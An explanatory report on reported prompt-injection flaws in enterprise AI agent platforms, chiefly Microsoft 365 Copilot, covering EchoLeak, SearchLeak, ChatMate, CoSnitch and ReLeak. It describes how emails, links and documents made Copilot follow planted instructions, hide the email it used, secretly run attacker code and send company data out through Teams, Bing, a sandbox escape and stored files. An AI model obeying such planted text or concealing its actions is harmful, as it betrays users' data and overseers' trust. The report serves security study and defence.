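# Security flaws reported in enterprise AI agent platforms, and what they show about agent risk

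## What is an enterprise agent platform, and how can text it reads make it leak data?

An enterprise agent platform is a product that a company uses to build or run AI agents that read its data and take actions in its systems. Each agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The platform gives the model access to the company's mail, files and customer records, and lets it carry out operations such as sending an email or changing a record. Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow sell such products. Since 2025, security researchers have published a series of reports showing how an outsider could extract company data by planting instructions in ordinary content, such as an email, that an agent then reads.

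Some of the products come ready to use. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office apps, and answers questions from the user's own emails, chats and documents. Gemini Enterprise does a similar job for companies that keep their data in many places. Google Cloud describes it as an intranet search tool, assistant and agent platform, with prebuilt connectors for Confluence, Jira, Microsoft SharePoint and ServiceNow. A connector lets an agent read from or act in another system. Examples of actions in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise concepts* include creating calendar events and editing issues in Jira, a project tracker. Google Cloud says it added calendar event creation in December 2025, Gmail labels in March 2026 and replies in Google Chat in May 2026.

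Other products are kits for building agents: Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI Agents. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* defines an agent as software that works out for itself what to do and in what order, uses outside systems and adjusts to the results. Building one can take little skill. According to Salesforce, an administrator who wants an agent to review travel expenses describes the job in plain language, and Agentforce generates the topics and instructions. The two groups overlap, since Gemini Enterprise also has a builder and Agentforce also comes with standard agents.

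### One request, from question to action

Suppose a purchasing manager asks Microsoft 365 Copilot what a supplier has written about a late delivery, then asks it to email her team a summary.

According to Microsoft, before Copilot sends her question to the model, it searches the company's Microsoft 365 data through a service called Microsoft Graph and adds what it finds to the question. Microsoft calls this step grounding; the general term is retrieval. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the model's response to the app in which she typed. Much of the text the model received may have come from other people, including the supplier, her colleagues, and anyone else who has written to her.

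Copilot retrieves data under her permissions, so it can fetch only what she could open herself. Microsoft presents this as a limit on the damage an attack can do, because an attacker who hijacks her session reaches no more than she can. The limit is real, but an office worker's mailbox, chats and shared files contain a lot of data. The permission check determines whether she may read an email, but not whether its sender should have any influence over what Copilot does next. A stranger's message passes because it is in her mailbox and she is allowed to read it.

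Sending the summary is a tool action, meaning an operation an agent can carry out. In Copilot, a feature called Cowork does this. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* lists it as available to business customers with a Copilot licence and usage-based billing. Cowork acts under the manager's own credentials. Before it sends an email, posts in Teams or modifies a file, it shows her an approval dialog, which includes a preview of the content for emails. She can choose "Don't ask again" to skip the dialog for similar actions in the rest of that conversation.

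A custom agent can act with the access of the person who built it rather than the person using it. In Copilot Studio, the builder, called the "maker", can connect a tool with their own login. Everyone who then uses the agent works through the maker's access, and Microsoft warns that a user might retrieve information or perform actions open only to the maker's account. The default settings allow both maker and user logins. An administrator can forbid maker credentials, but then agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because nobody is there to sign in.

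Salesforce says its employee agents log in as the person they are helping, so a manager and a junior colleague see different records through the same agent. An agent that serves customers runs under its own account and can see whatever that account can see. On ServiceNow's platform, the identity may change partway through a request. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, the platform checks the rights of the person who calls the agent, and the agent then runs under the identity its builder configured. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* lists two options for that identity. The default is a "dynamic user", which is the caller. The other is an "AI user", which Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes as a new type of account. Administrators can also list the roles that an agent may inherit from its caller, which ServiceNow's *Permissions-based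 access control* calls role masking.

### Why the model cannot tell an instruction from a document

These permission checks do not apply inside the model, which receives the manager's question and the supplier's email as a single run of text. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, describes how an application joins external text to the user's instruction and feeds the combination to the LLM. The model is useful because developers have trained it to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that it can follow them whatever their source. He adds that the outcome varies from one run to the next, so an application's developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in documents and still not know whether it will do so every time.

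Older software had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For years, an attacker could type a command into an ordinary field on a web page and have the database execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database never reads data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent, because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token, a small unit of text. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or they can mark which passages are data. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks outside text by putting delimiters around it, inserting a special character throughout it or encoding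 it. David C objects that such methods impose a distinction on a technology that has none. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees about the mechanism but worries that the name leads engineers to expect a similar fix. Microsoft's position is close to theirs. It calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern LLMs and says that detecting every case with certainty is an open research problem.

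In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to get the model past its rules. Willison calls this jailbreaking and thinks confusing it with prompt injection does harm, because developers who think injection means getting a chatbot to embarrass its maker conclude that it doesn't concern them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user may only have asked for a summary. Microsoft calls the direct kind UPIA (user prompt injection attack) and the indirect kind XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), a term that appears in many reports on its products.

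Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. The paper described attacks against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion tools and against test applications that the team built. In one case, invisible text on a web page could influence the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The paper also classified delivery methods. An attacker can leave instructions where a search will find them, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them in. A short first instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

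The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that such attacks could work but not how often they would. The paper also forecast that assistants able to read email, reach personal data and send messages could be compromised by attacks with no human involved, and that an email containing injected instructions might spread like a computer worm through a mail program that both reads and writes messages. It listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among that year's newly announced products.

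### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent that follows a planted instruction does not necessarily leak anything. Theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The purchasing manager's assistant has the first two by design, because grounding supplies the private data and a mailbox is full of text from outsiders. Whether the assistant is dangerous in Willison's sense therefore depends largely on whether it can send data out.

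Security researchers call that third element an exfiltration channel, meaning any route by which data leaves the company for a place the attacker can read. Microsoft describes four. First, the model's answer may include an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to that server without a click. Second, the answer may include a link that works the same way, except that the user has to click it. Third, an agent with tools may send the data directly, for instance by writing it to a public code repository. Fourth, the attacker may use a covert channel, learning perhaps one bit (a yes or a no) each time by observing whether the agent used a tool.

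Willison lists more than a dozen products that had the problem between April 2023 and June 2025, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak. A vendor can do that when it controls how its product sends data out. When customers combine tools from different suppliers, though, no single vendor sees the whole arrangement. Willison advises these customers to avoid the combination, which is hard for a company that bought an agent platform to connect its systems.

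The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An agent with no external channel can still do damage inside the company. Microsoft's examples of unintended actions are running commands with the victim's privileges and sending colleagues phishing links from the victim's real account, which would pass the standard checks for forged email.

A second idea from computer security, the confused deputy, covers both kinds of harm. An attacker tricks a program that has more authority than the attacker into using that authority on the attacker's behalf. In the example above, Copilot is the deputy, the authority is the manager's access, and the attacker can be anyone able to write to her. David C argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so a company has to reduce the risk and the impact, then decide whether it can accept what remains. If it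 can't, he writes, the task may be a poor use for an LLM.

He endorses a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent much of what companies want a mail assistant to do, such as looking up an internal record to answer a customer. Maker credentials can do the opposite, giving the agent more authority than the person using it has.

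### The usual controls

Vendors place controls at several points as a request is processed. Microsoft divides them into probabilistic controls, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic controls, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

An injection classifier is a filter that tries to recognise injected instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft trained its version, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. It is probabilistic, as any such filter must be at present.

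Output redaction removes or disables risky parts of the model's answer, typically links and images that point outside the company, before the user sees them. An allow-list, the list of web addresses to which a product may send requests, often determines what counts as risky. Content Security Policy (CSP) applies a similar restriction in the browser. It limits the sites from which a page may load images and other resources, and so targets the image route described above. These controls don't judge whether an instruction is malicious, so they block any route they cover completely, even if the injection has succeeded.

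Human confirmation comes last, at the tool action. This setting makes the agent ask a person before acting, as Cowork's dialog does. Outlook's drafting feature has a simpler form, in which Copilot writes the text and the user has to press send.

### The vocabulary of vulnerability reports

Most of what the public knows about these flaws comes from researchers who reported them privately to the vendor first. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, researchers hold back the details until the vendor has had time to repair the flaw. Many vendors pay a reward, called a bounty, for such reports. Microsoft directs people who find flaws in Copilot to its AI bounty programme.

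A flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by that June (Willison, 2025). A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. It is calculated from properties such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly the flaw exposes data. Reports call an attack zero-click when it needs no click or approval from the victim beyond normal use of the product.

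Agent platforms mostly run on the vendor's own computers, so the vendor usually repairs a flaw there. This server-side fix protects all customers at once and leaves them nothing to install. Because customers have no update to notice, they may not learn that a flaw existed unless the vendor or the researcher publishes something about it.

What counts as a flaw depends on the vendor's definition. Because any text put into a model is meant to influence its output, Microsoft calls a successful injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data leaving the company or an action the user did not intend. By that standard, showing that Copilot followed a planted instruction is not enough to show a vulnerability.

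## How did one email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data?

By that standard, EchoLeak was a vulnerability. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, showed that one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an employee's data to a server the stranger controlled, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished a server-side fix in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Ravia (2025), who leads the research team, now part of Cato Networks, gives the fullest account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

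Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw found in a major AI application. Willison (2025) regards it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown against a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible because, according to Ravia, earlier attacks required the user to direct the chatbot to malicious content, or could steal only a narrow range of data. EchoLeak required only that the employee use Copilot normally.

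### What the attacker could send and what Copilot could read

The attacker had no account at the company and could not question Copilot, which answers only employees. But the attacker could send an email, and Ravia says any sender address would have worked. In *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study based on the public reports, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the company ran ordinary spam filters and that the email passed them because it contained only text and no malware.

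According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the employee asked Copilot about a topic that the email mentioned, such as taking leave. Copilot then retrieved the stranger's email along with the other material for its answer. The attack was zero-click, but the attacker still had to wait for the employee to ask a suitable question.

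Aim Labs tried to improve those odds. Many retrieval systems represent each passage of text as a point in a mathematical space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together, and fetch the passages nearest to the question. A short email on one subject would come up for few questions, so the team wrote a long one covering many routine personnel subjects, expecting Copilot to split it into pieces that would each match different questions. Ravia acknowledges that the team did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked. He reports that the email came up for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

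Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, Teams chats and the SharePoint sites open to them, but the attack could take only what was in the model's context, the text it was given when it wrote its answer. By Ravia's account, that included the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question, and background details such as the user's and company's names. The email told the model to pick out the most sensitive information it had. An employee who asked one question about parental leave might have exposed very little, while one who had spent the morning discussing an acquisition in the same conversation could have exposed that.

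### Four controls that failed

Microsoft had placed several controls between an incoming email and an outside server. The first was an injection classifier, which should have kept the planted instructions from reaching the model. It relied on injected instructions looking different from ordinary mail. Aim Labs phrased the instructions as requests to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, so the email looked like an ordinary request from one person to another. Ravia thinks detecting such an email is inherently difficult, though not quite impossible, and says developers lack good collections of real injections to train a classifier on. Reddy and Gujral say the classifier would have flagged a crude command addressed to Copilot, but they did not test this.

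Once the model was following the instructions, the attacker needed a way to get the data out. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers, which should have prevented theft by link. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that has more than one way to write a link. The filter caught the usual form and missed a less common one, which the chat window still displayed as a working link. At this point the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

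An image could leak data without a click, and Microsoft knew about this danger. It credits an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, with reporting a similar image leak, and says that after each report it looks for variants as well as fixing the specific flaw. Copilot's filter did remove outside images, but as with links, it missed those written in the less common notation.

Content Security Policy should still have stopped the image from loading, because Microsoft's allow-list for Copilot's page did not include the attacker's server. Nearly everything on the list belonged to Microsoft. The protection depended on approved services not forwarding requests elsewhere, and Aim Labs searched the list for one that would.

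The team first found a SharePoint function that fetched content from any address it received. It worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, which few people would do for a stranger. A Microsoft Teams service did the same thing without an invitation. The model wrote an image address that pointed to the Teams service and contained the attacker's address with the stolen data attached. When the browser requested the image from Teams, Teams sent a request containing the data to the attacker's server.

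The request looked legitimate because the browser was contacting Microsoft, which CSP allowed. CSP had no control over what the Microsoft server did afterwards. A company monitoring its own network would probably not have noticed anything either, since employees' computers connect to Teams all day. Willison calls the service an open redirect, meaning a page that sends the browser on to another site. Ravia says a redirect would not have been enough, because the browser would not follow one when loading an image, so the service had to fetch the outside address itself. TechRadar reported a 2026 attack on Copilot that used Bing in the same way.

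Aim Labs also made the attack hard to notice. Copilot normally shows which documents it used for an answer, but the email included an instruction never to mention the email, which Copilot followed. Reddy and Gujral say that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Three of these failures were ordinary engineering mistakes. A programmer can make a filter recognise every form of link and image, and can stop a Teams service from fetching arbitrary addresses. The classifier's failure can't be fixed this way, for the reasons given earlier. Microsoft says it assumes some injections will succeed and designs its products so that those cause no harm. That design relied on the filters on Copilot's output and the browser rule to prevent harm whenever the classifier missed an injection. Each reliably blocked the cases it covered, but Aim Labs found cases that it didn't cover.

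### The repair

Fixing the flaw took Microsoft five months, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but further security problems emerged in May. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May.

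Microsoft told customers little about the flaw. The CVE entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes it in one sentence as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on the CVSS scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Neither the entry nor Microsoft's statement to Goldman specifies which of the four controls the company changed, but the statement mentions further "defense-in-depth measures" that Microsoft was still putting in place.

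Microsoft's disclosure reported no exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the company told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. Aim Labs knew of no victims. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Because the attack ran through Microsoft's servers, the company is in the best position to know, and outsiders can't easily check. Ravia told customers that their organisations had very likely been at risk until the fix, since as far as he knew no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

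### Does "LLM scope violation" name anything new?

Aim Labs introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step of the attack. Ravia defines it as an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, making the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The scope here is the email's, since a message from outside the company should not give access to data inside it. Goldman describes the model as going beyond what it is authorised to handle, which could mislead because Copilot stayed within the employee's permissions throughout.

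Ravia argues for a separate term by comparing the attack to a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. One variety got its own name, the stack overflow, and he says this was important in developing a specific defence, the stack canary, which makes most such bugs impossible to exploit. He hopes that a narrower name for this attack will lead to equally specific defences.

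As Ravia defines it, every scope violation is an indirect prompt injection, since the instructions come from content the attacker supplied. Other indirect prompt injections don't draw on private data. For example, a planted instruction could make Copilot misreport what an email says, or make an agent send phishing links to colleagues. A scope violation can also happen without exfiltration, because a model can collect trusted data at a stranger's request and have no way to send it out. The term singles out a step that neither of the older terms does, between the model following an instruction and the data leaving the company.

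Willison does not think this step needs a name. He sees EchoLeak as one more result of the model's inability to account for where its text came from. He is right about the cause, and Ravia himself says that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for the attack. The term would still be useful if it led to a defence.

A filter could, for example, look for outside text that requests inside data, whether or not the text mentions an AI. EchoLeak's email contained such a request, but so do some legitimate emails. When a customer asks for a copy of the last invoice and an employee asks Copilot to draft a reply, the customer's words should lead the model to company records. The difference is that the employee has consented, which a filter cannot tell from the email. Aim sells filters for this purpose, but Ravia gives no figures for how well they work. A stack canary is much simpler,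 since it only has to detect that a known value in memory has changed.

The term "scope violation" is more useful as a design rule. Information-flow control is an established technique that tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about what it may influence. Microsoft has applied it to agents in a research system called FIDES, which it says can block indirect injection deterministically. Such a system could enforce a rule that outside text may not cause an agent to use internal data unless the user agrees, and "scope violation" describes a breach of that rule well. Microsoft presents FIDES as research, not as a part of Copilot.

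### What Reddy and Gujral proposed, and what Microsoft adopted

Reddy and Gujral state in their limitations that they worked only from public information and ran no experiments. One sentence of the paper mentions "our tests", but it concerns a table that they label theoretical. Their proposals are best read as reasoned suggestions.

They would first separate outside text from the rest of the prompt by putting it between tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. They call this a hard separation and say it could have blocked EchoLeak. But, like Microsoft's Spotlighting, it works only if the model ignores instructions in the marked text. Microsoft says it uses Spotlighting internally but doesn't say whether Copilot had it when Aim Labs attacked.

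They also want stronger filtering of incoming text, including removing unapproved web addresses before the model sees them. According to the paper, Microsoft had already changed Copilot to strip embedded images and the less common form of link from outside content, but the paper gives no source for this. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a customer notice dated 9 July, later announced a filter in Defender for Office 365, its email security product, that looks for injected instructions in incoming mail. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Defender treats such messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before they reach a mailbox. The filter is on by default for customers with the product's higher tier, Plan 2, and general release is planned for early September 2026. It can catch an email earlier than Copilot's own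 classifier could, but it also has to recognise the injection, and the EchoLeak email was written to look like normal business mail.

To stop data from leaving, the paper recommends an allow-list for links in Copilot's answers, a stricter CSP and a signed media proxy, which fetches an image only if the address carries a valid signature. The proxy would have dealt directly with the flaw in Teams, because an attacker could not produce the signature. A stricter CSP would have helped only if Microsoft had left the Teams service off the policy's list of allowed sites, and the paper's advice to allow only a company's own sites would not by itself have excluded it. Microsoft says that it removes unnecessary ways for data to leave Copilot, but does not list which. Human confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak, because no one asked Copilot to send anything and the data left when the browser loaded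 an image.

The paper's proposal closest to the idea of scope is provenance-based access control, under which Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside content only when the employee asked for it. According to the paper, if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak "fails by design". The paper's table nevertheless marks this measure as failing against zero-click exfiltration, perhaps because the table rates each measure against each step separately.

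The paper says that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" included options of this sort, and *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, a blog post by the security vendor SOC Prime, also describes a setting that blocks external email. Microsoft's roadmap indicates that a general control came later. On 12 May 2026, about a year after the fix, Microsoft created a roadmap entry for a rule that keeps external email out of Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). The rule is part of Purview, Microsoft's data protection product, and was in public preview by July. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) gives late January 2027 for general release. According to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, the rule is off until an administrator creates a policy.

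When the rule is on, Copilot ignores any message whose sender's domain does not belong to the company, including messages that arrived before the administrator switched it on. The messages stay in the inbox. If the rule had been on and had covered the mailbox that received the EchoLeak email, Copilot would not have retrieved the email, however well Aim Labs had disguised it. The rule is therefore a stronger defence than a classifier against attacks sent by outside email. However, the rule checks only the sender's domain, so an outside message that a colleague forwards would presumably count as internal, and it does not apply to instructions in a shared document.

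It also removes much of what people want from the assistant. If the purchasing manager asked what a supplier wrote about a late delivery, the assistant could not use the supplier's email to answer. Office 365 IT Pros expects some companies to object for this reason and suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives. It also found that the rule treats mail from sister companies as external when they have separate Microsoft 365 accounts, even if those accounts are formally linked.

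## Why did Microsoft 365 Copilot leak again after the first fix?

Microsoft's 2025 fix stopped EchoLeak, but the conditions that made the attack possible remained. Copilot still read text written by strangers, the model could still follow that text as if it came from the user, and Copilot's output could still make Microsoft's servers contact outside addresses. Between June and December 2026, three research teams published attacks that exploited these conditions and revealed five more ways for data to leave Microsoft 365 Copilot, two of them through Bing. Microsoft has patched all five.

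### SearchLeak: a link that asked the question

Varonis Threat Labs, at the security company Varonis, reported SearchLeak. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and multi-factor authentication (MFA) codes among the data an attacker could steal. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber response team, ThaiCERT, adds files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Many services send short MFA codes to confirm a login, so an attacker who obtains one in time may be able to enter a different system.

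The attacker sent the employee a link to Copilot's own search page. A web address can include search terms, and this one included an instruction. The employee only had to click the link. Copilot then searched the employee's emails, took the title of one and put it in the address of an image. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection, because the instruction sits in a parameter, a labelled part of the web address. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews calls it a close relative of ordinary prompt injection.

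Microsoft's injection classifier looks for instructions in content that Copilot retrieves, such as the EchoLeak email, but in SearchLeak the attacker's text arrived as the employee's own question. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from documents would have followed it, because the text was where the user's instructions go. Microsoft's later rule for keeping external email out of Copilot would not have helped either, since Copilot never had to read the email that contained the link.

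The attacker did need the victim to click a link, which was probably easier to achieve than usual because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address. ThaiCERT warns that anti-phishing tools and web filters may have difficulty recognising such a link. An employee who checked the address before clicking would have found nothing wrong with it.

Attackers needed two more flaws to get the data out. Like EchoLeak, the attack relied on the browser loading an image. The Ars Technica article describes Microsoft's control for this, which wrapped Copilot's answer so that the browser would display any web page code in it as plain text instead of acting on it.

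Copilot applied that wrapping only after it had finished the answer. But the answer appears on screen while the model is still writing it, and during that time the browser treated the text as part of a live page. If the unfinished answer included an image, the browser requested it immediately, before the wrapping could prevent it. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

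The browser's Content Security Policy would have blocked an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Varonis found that Bing would itself fetch an outside image when given the image's address. The browser therefore sent Bing a request containing the attacker's address with the stolen title attached, and Bing's server delivered the title to the attacker by requesting that address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request of the attacker's choosing. In EchoLeak, Teams had relayed the stolen data to the attacker.

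CPO Magazine points out that two of the three steps were old-fashioned web flaws. Engineers can repair those by cleaning each piece of an answer before the browser receives it and by stopping a server from fetching addresses that a stranger supplies. Microsoft rated the chain critical, assigned it CVE-2026-42824 and patched it in June, days before Varonis published its findings. CPO Magazine reports that the patch neutralised the chain. Repairing any one of the three steps would have done that, so the patch may not have changed what Bing would fetch.

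### ChatMate: out through the machine under the sandbox

The other two teams found routes that did not depend on the browser. In Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), Ori Lahav describes an attack on the part of Copilot that runs programs. The team from Rubrik, a data security company, presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August.

Language models are poor at mechanical calculation, so when a user asks Copilot to analyse a spreadsheet or produce a PDF, the model writes a short Python program, runs it and reads the result. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from everything else. Lahav tested the isolation at length and found most of it sound. The sandbox had no working internet connection, and he could not reach other users' sessions from it.

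The attack began with a Word document that looked like routine business correspondence but contained hidden instructions. The victim uploaded it and asked Copilot to fill in the details. The hidden text made Copilot run the attacker's code and instructed it not to tell the victim. Copilot's safety layer blocked code that appeared to inspect its surroundings, but it relied on how the code looked, so the team disguised theirs as a harmless task. Copilot occasionally examined the disguised code first and declined to run it, but Lahav thinks a better disguise would have prevented this.

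Rubrik says that an email like EchoLeak's, or any other form of prompt injection, could have delivered the same instructions. The new part of the attack was the escape from the sandbox. The sandbox is a container, an isolated package of software that shares a host machine with other components. One of those components belonged to Azure's container runtime, the software that manages containers in Microsoft's cloud. It accepted requests from inside the sandbox without authentication and did not properly check the file names in them. Lahav used it to write files on the host, outside the sandbox, and then to run his own code there with full privileges.

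Microsoft had blocked network access for the sandbox container, but the host machine still had internet access because it needed a connection to do its work. Once the attacker's code was running on the host, it could send data from the sandbox to an outside server.

At first Lahav thought this was of limited use, because an attacker would get only what passed through the sandbox, such as a spreadsheet the victim had uploaded, and almost none of a company's mail, files and chats goes there. Then he realised that the connection could carry text in as well as out. The hidden instructions told Copilot to treat the program's output as new instructions and to send back its replies. The attacker could then type a request, have Copilot carry it out with the victim's access, read the full answer and type another, until the conversation reached its turn limit. Rubrik calls this "remote prompt execution".

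An EchoLeak attacker had to write the instructions in advance and take whatever was in the model's context. With ChatMate, the attacker could base each request on the previous answer, for example by asking for files related to an acquisition it mentioned. Both attacks were limited by the victim's permissions, but an interactive attacker can use much more of what those permissions allow.

Lahav first worked through the steps from his own Copilot account. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time he recorded the full demonstration, so he simulated the connection to the attacker's server. He says the rest was real. He also found that code on the host could not reach other customers, because Azure had given the session its own machine.

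Rubrik counts five issues across four Microsoft products, all in Azure's sandbox service and container runtime, so little of this was a flaw in how Copilot handles text. Callahan, writing for Forkast, lists the escape, CVE-2026-32193, under Azure Kubernetes Service, which companies use to run their own software. A review of Copilot's links and images would not have found it, and a security team that searched the CVE database for "Copilot" might have missed it too. Joe Hladik, who heads Rubrik's team, discussed the finding in SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), which treats it as an example of familiar techniques having wider consequences once an assistant is connected to company data. Rubrik reported the flaws in February 2026 and says Microsoft had fixed the escape by mid-April, but Callahan dates the patch to June.

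Rubrik acknowledges that Varonis had come close to the same idea with Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot for personal accounts. The attack needed a single click, according to Taler's *Reprompt* (2026). Rubrik says the attacker's server then kept sending Copilot new instructions based on its earlier answers, through Copilot's legitimate internet access. Varonis published Reprompt in January 2026 and later published CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws in the same product. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the researchers found CoSnitch by asking Copilot why it had refused their requests and using its explanations to map its defences. As in SearchLeak, one click on a link made Copilot run a prompt the attacker had written. That exposed what the victim had told Copilot, along with their Gmail, Google Drive and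 calendar if they had connected them. A web page that the victim asked Copilot to summarise could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, which would remain there after a password change. Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025. Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the CVE record as CVE-2026-24301, dated 18 August 2026, and Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything.

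### ReLeak: the EchoLeak team returns

The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot again in 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three zero-click attacks on 3 December. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot. Agents can try many more wordings than a person would, which helps because Copilot's response to the same prompt can change from one run to the next.

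As in EchoLeak, the attack came through an email that Copilot read while handling a normal request. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's explanation of how the instructions got past Microsoft's injection defences. Copilot refused a direct command but complied when the email presented the same thing as a routine business requirement it had to meet to finish the employee's task. The EchoLeak email had used a similar disguise. A classifier that catches only direct commands offers little protection from someone who has read about EchoLeak.

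Once Copilot was following the email, Cato had three ways to get data out, and each worked on its own.

The Bing route resembled the one in SearchLeak. Copilot put confidential information in an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server by fetching that address. TechRadar says Teams fetched the address, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both say Bing did. TechRadar also says Microsoft introduced Content Security Policy after EchoLeak, but Aim Labs already had to get around it in EchoLeak, so the article has probably mixed up the two attacks.

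The document route worked without a browser. Cato made Copilot create a file containing a link with stolen data in the address. After Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, a Microsoft service that processes stored files in the background visited the link. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico reports that the data could leave even after the employee had closed the chat. Filters on Copilot's answers would presumably have missed the link, because it was in the file and the chat would have shown only that Copilot had created a file.

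The sandbox route used the same program-running feature as ChatMate. Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico, but Cato's code sent confidential information directly from the sandbox to an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine says the researchers found ways around the network restrictions but does not describe them. Rubrik had needed to break out onto the host machine to reach the internet, but nothing in the press accounts suggests that Cato did.

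These attacks, like EchoLeak, required no approval from the employee. Copilot displayed an image, saved a file or ran a calculation, all things employees ask it to do every day. If each of these actions required confirmation, people would soon click through the dialogs without reading them.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched the sandbox route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about them in December, only the sandbox flaw, CVE-2026-78501, had a public CVE record. The records for the Bing flaw (CVE-2026-124115) and the document flaw (CVE-2026-124132) were still "reserved", meaning Microsoft had not published any details, so the public account of those two came only from Cato. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. Its researchers believe an attacker could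 combine all three routes in one attack, but they did not demonstrate this.

### Too little progress?

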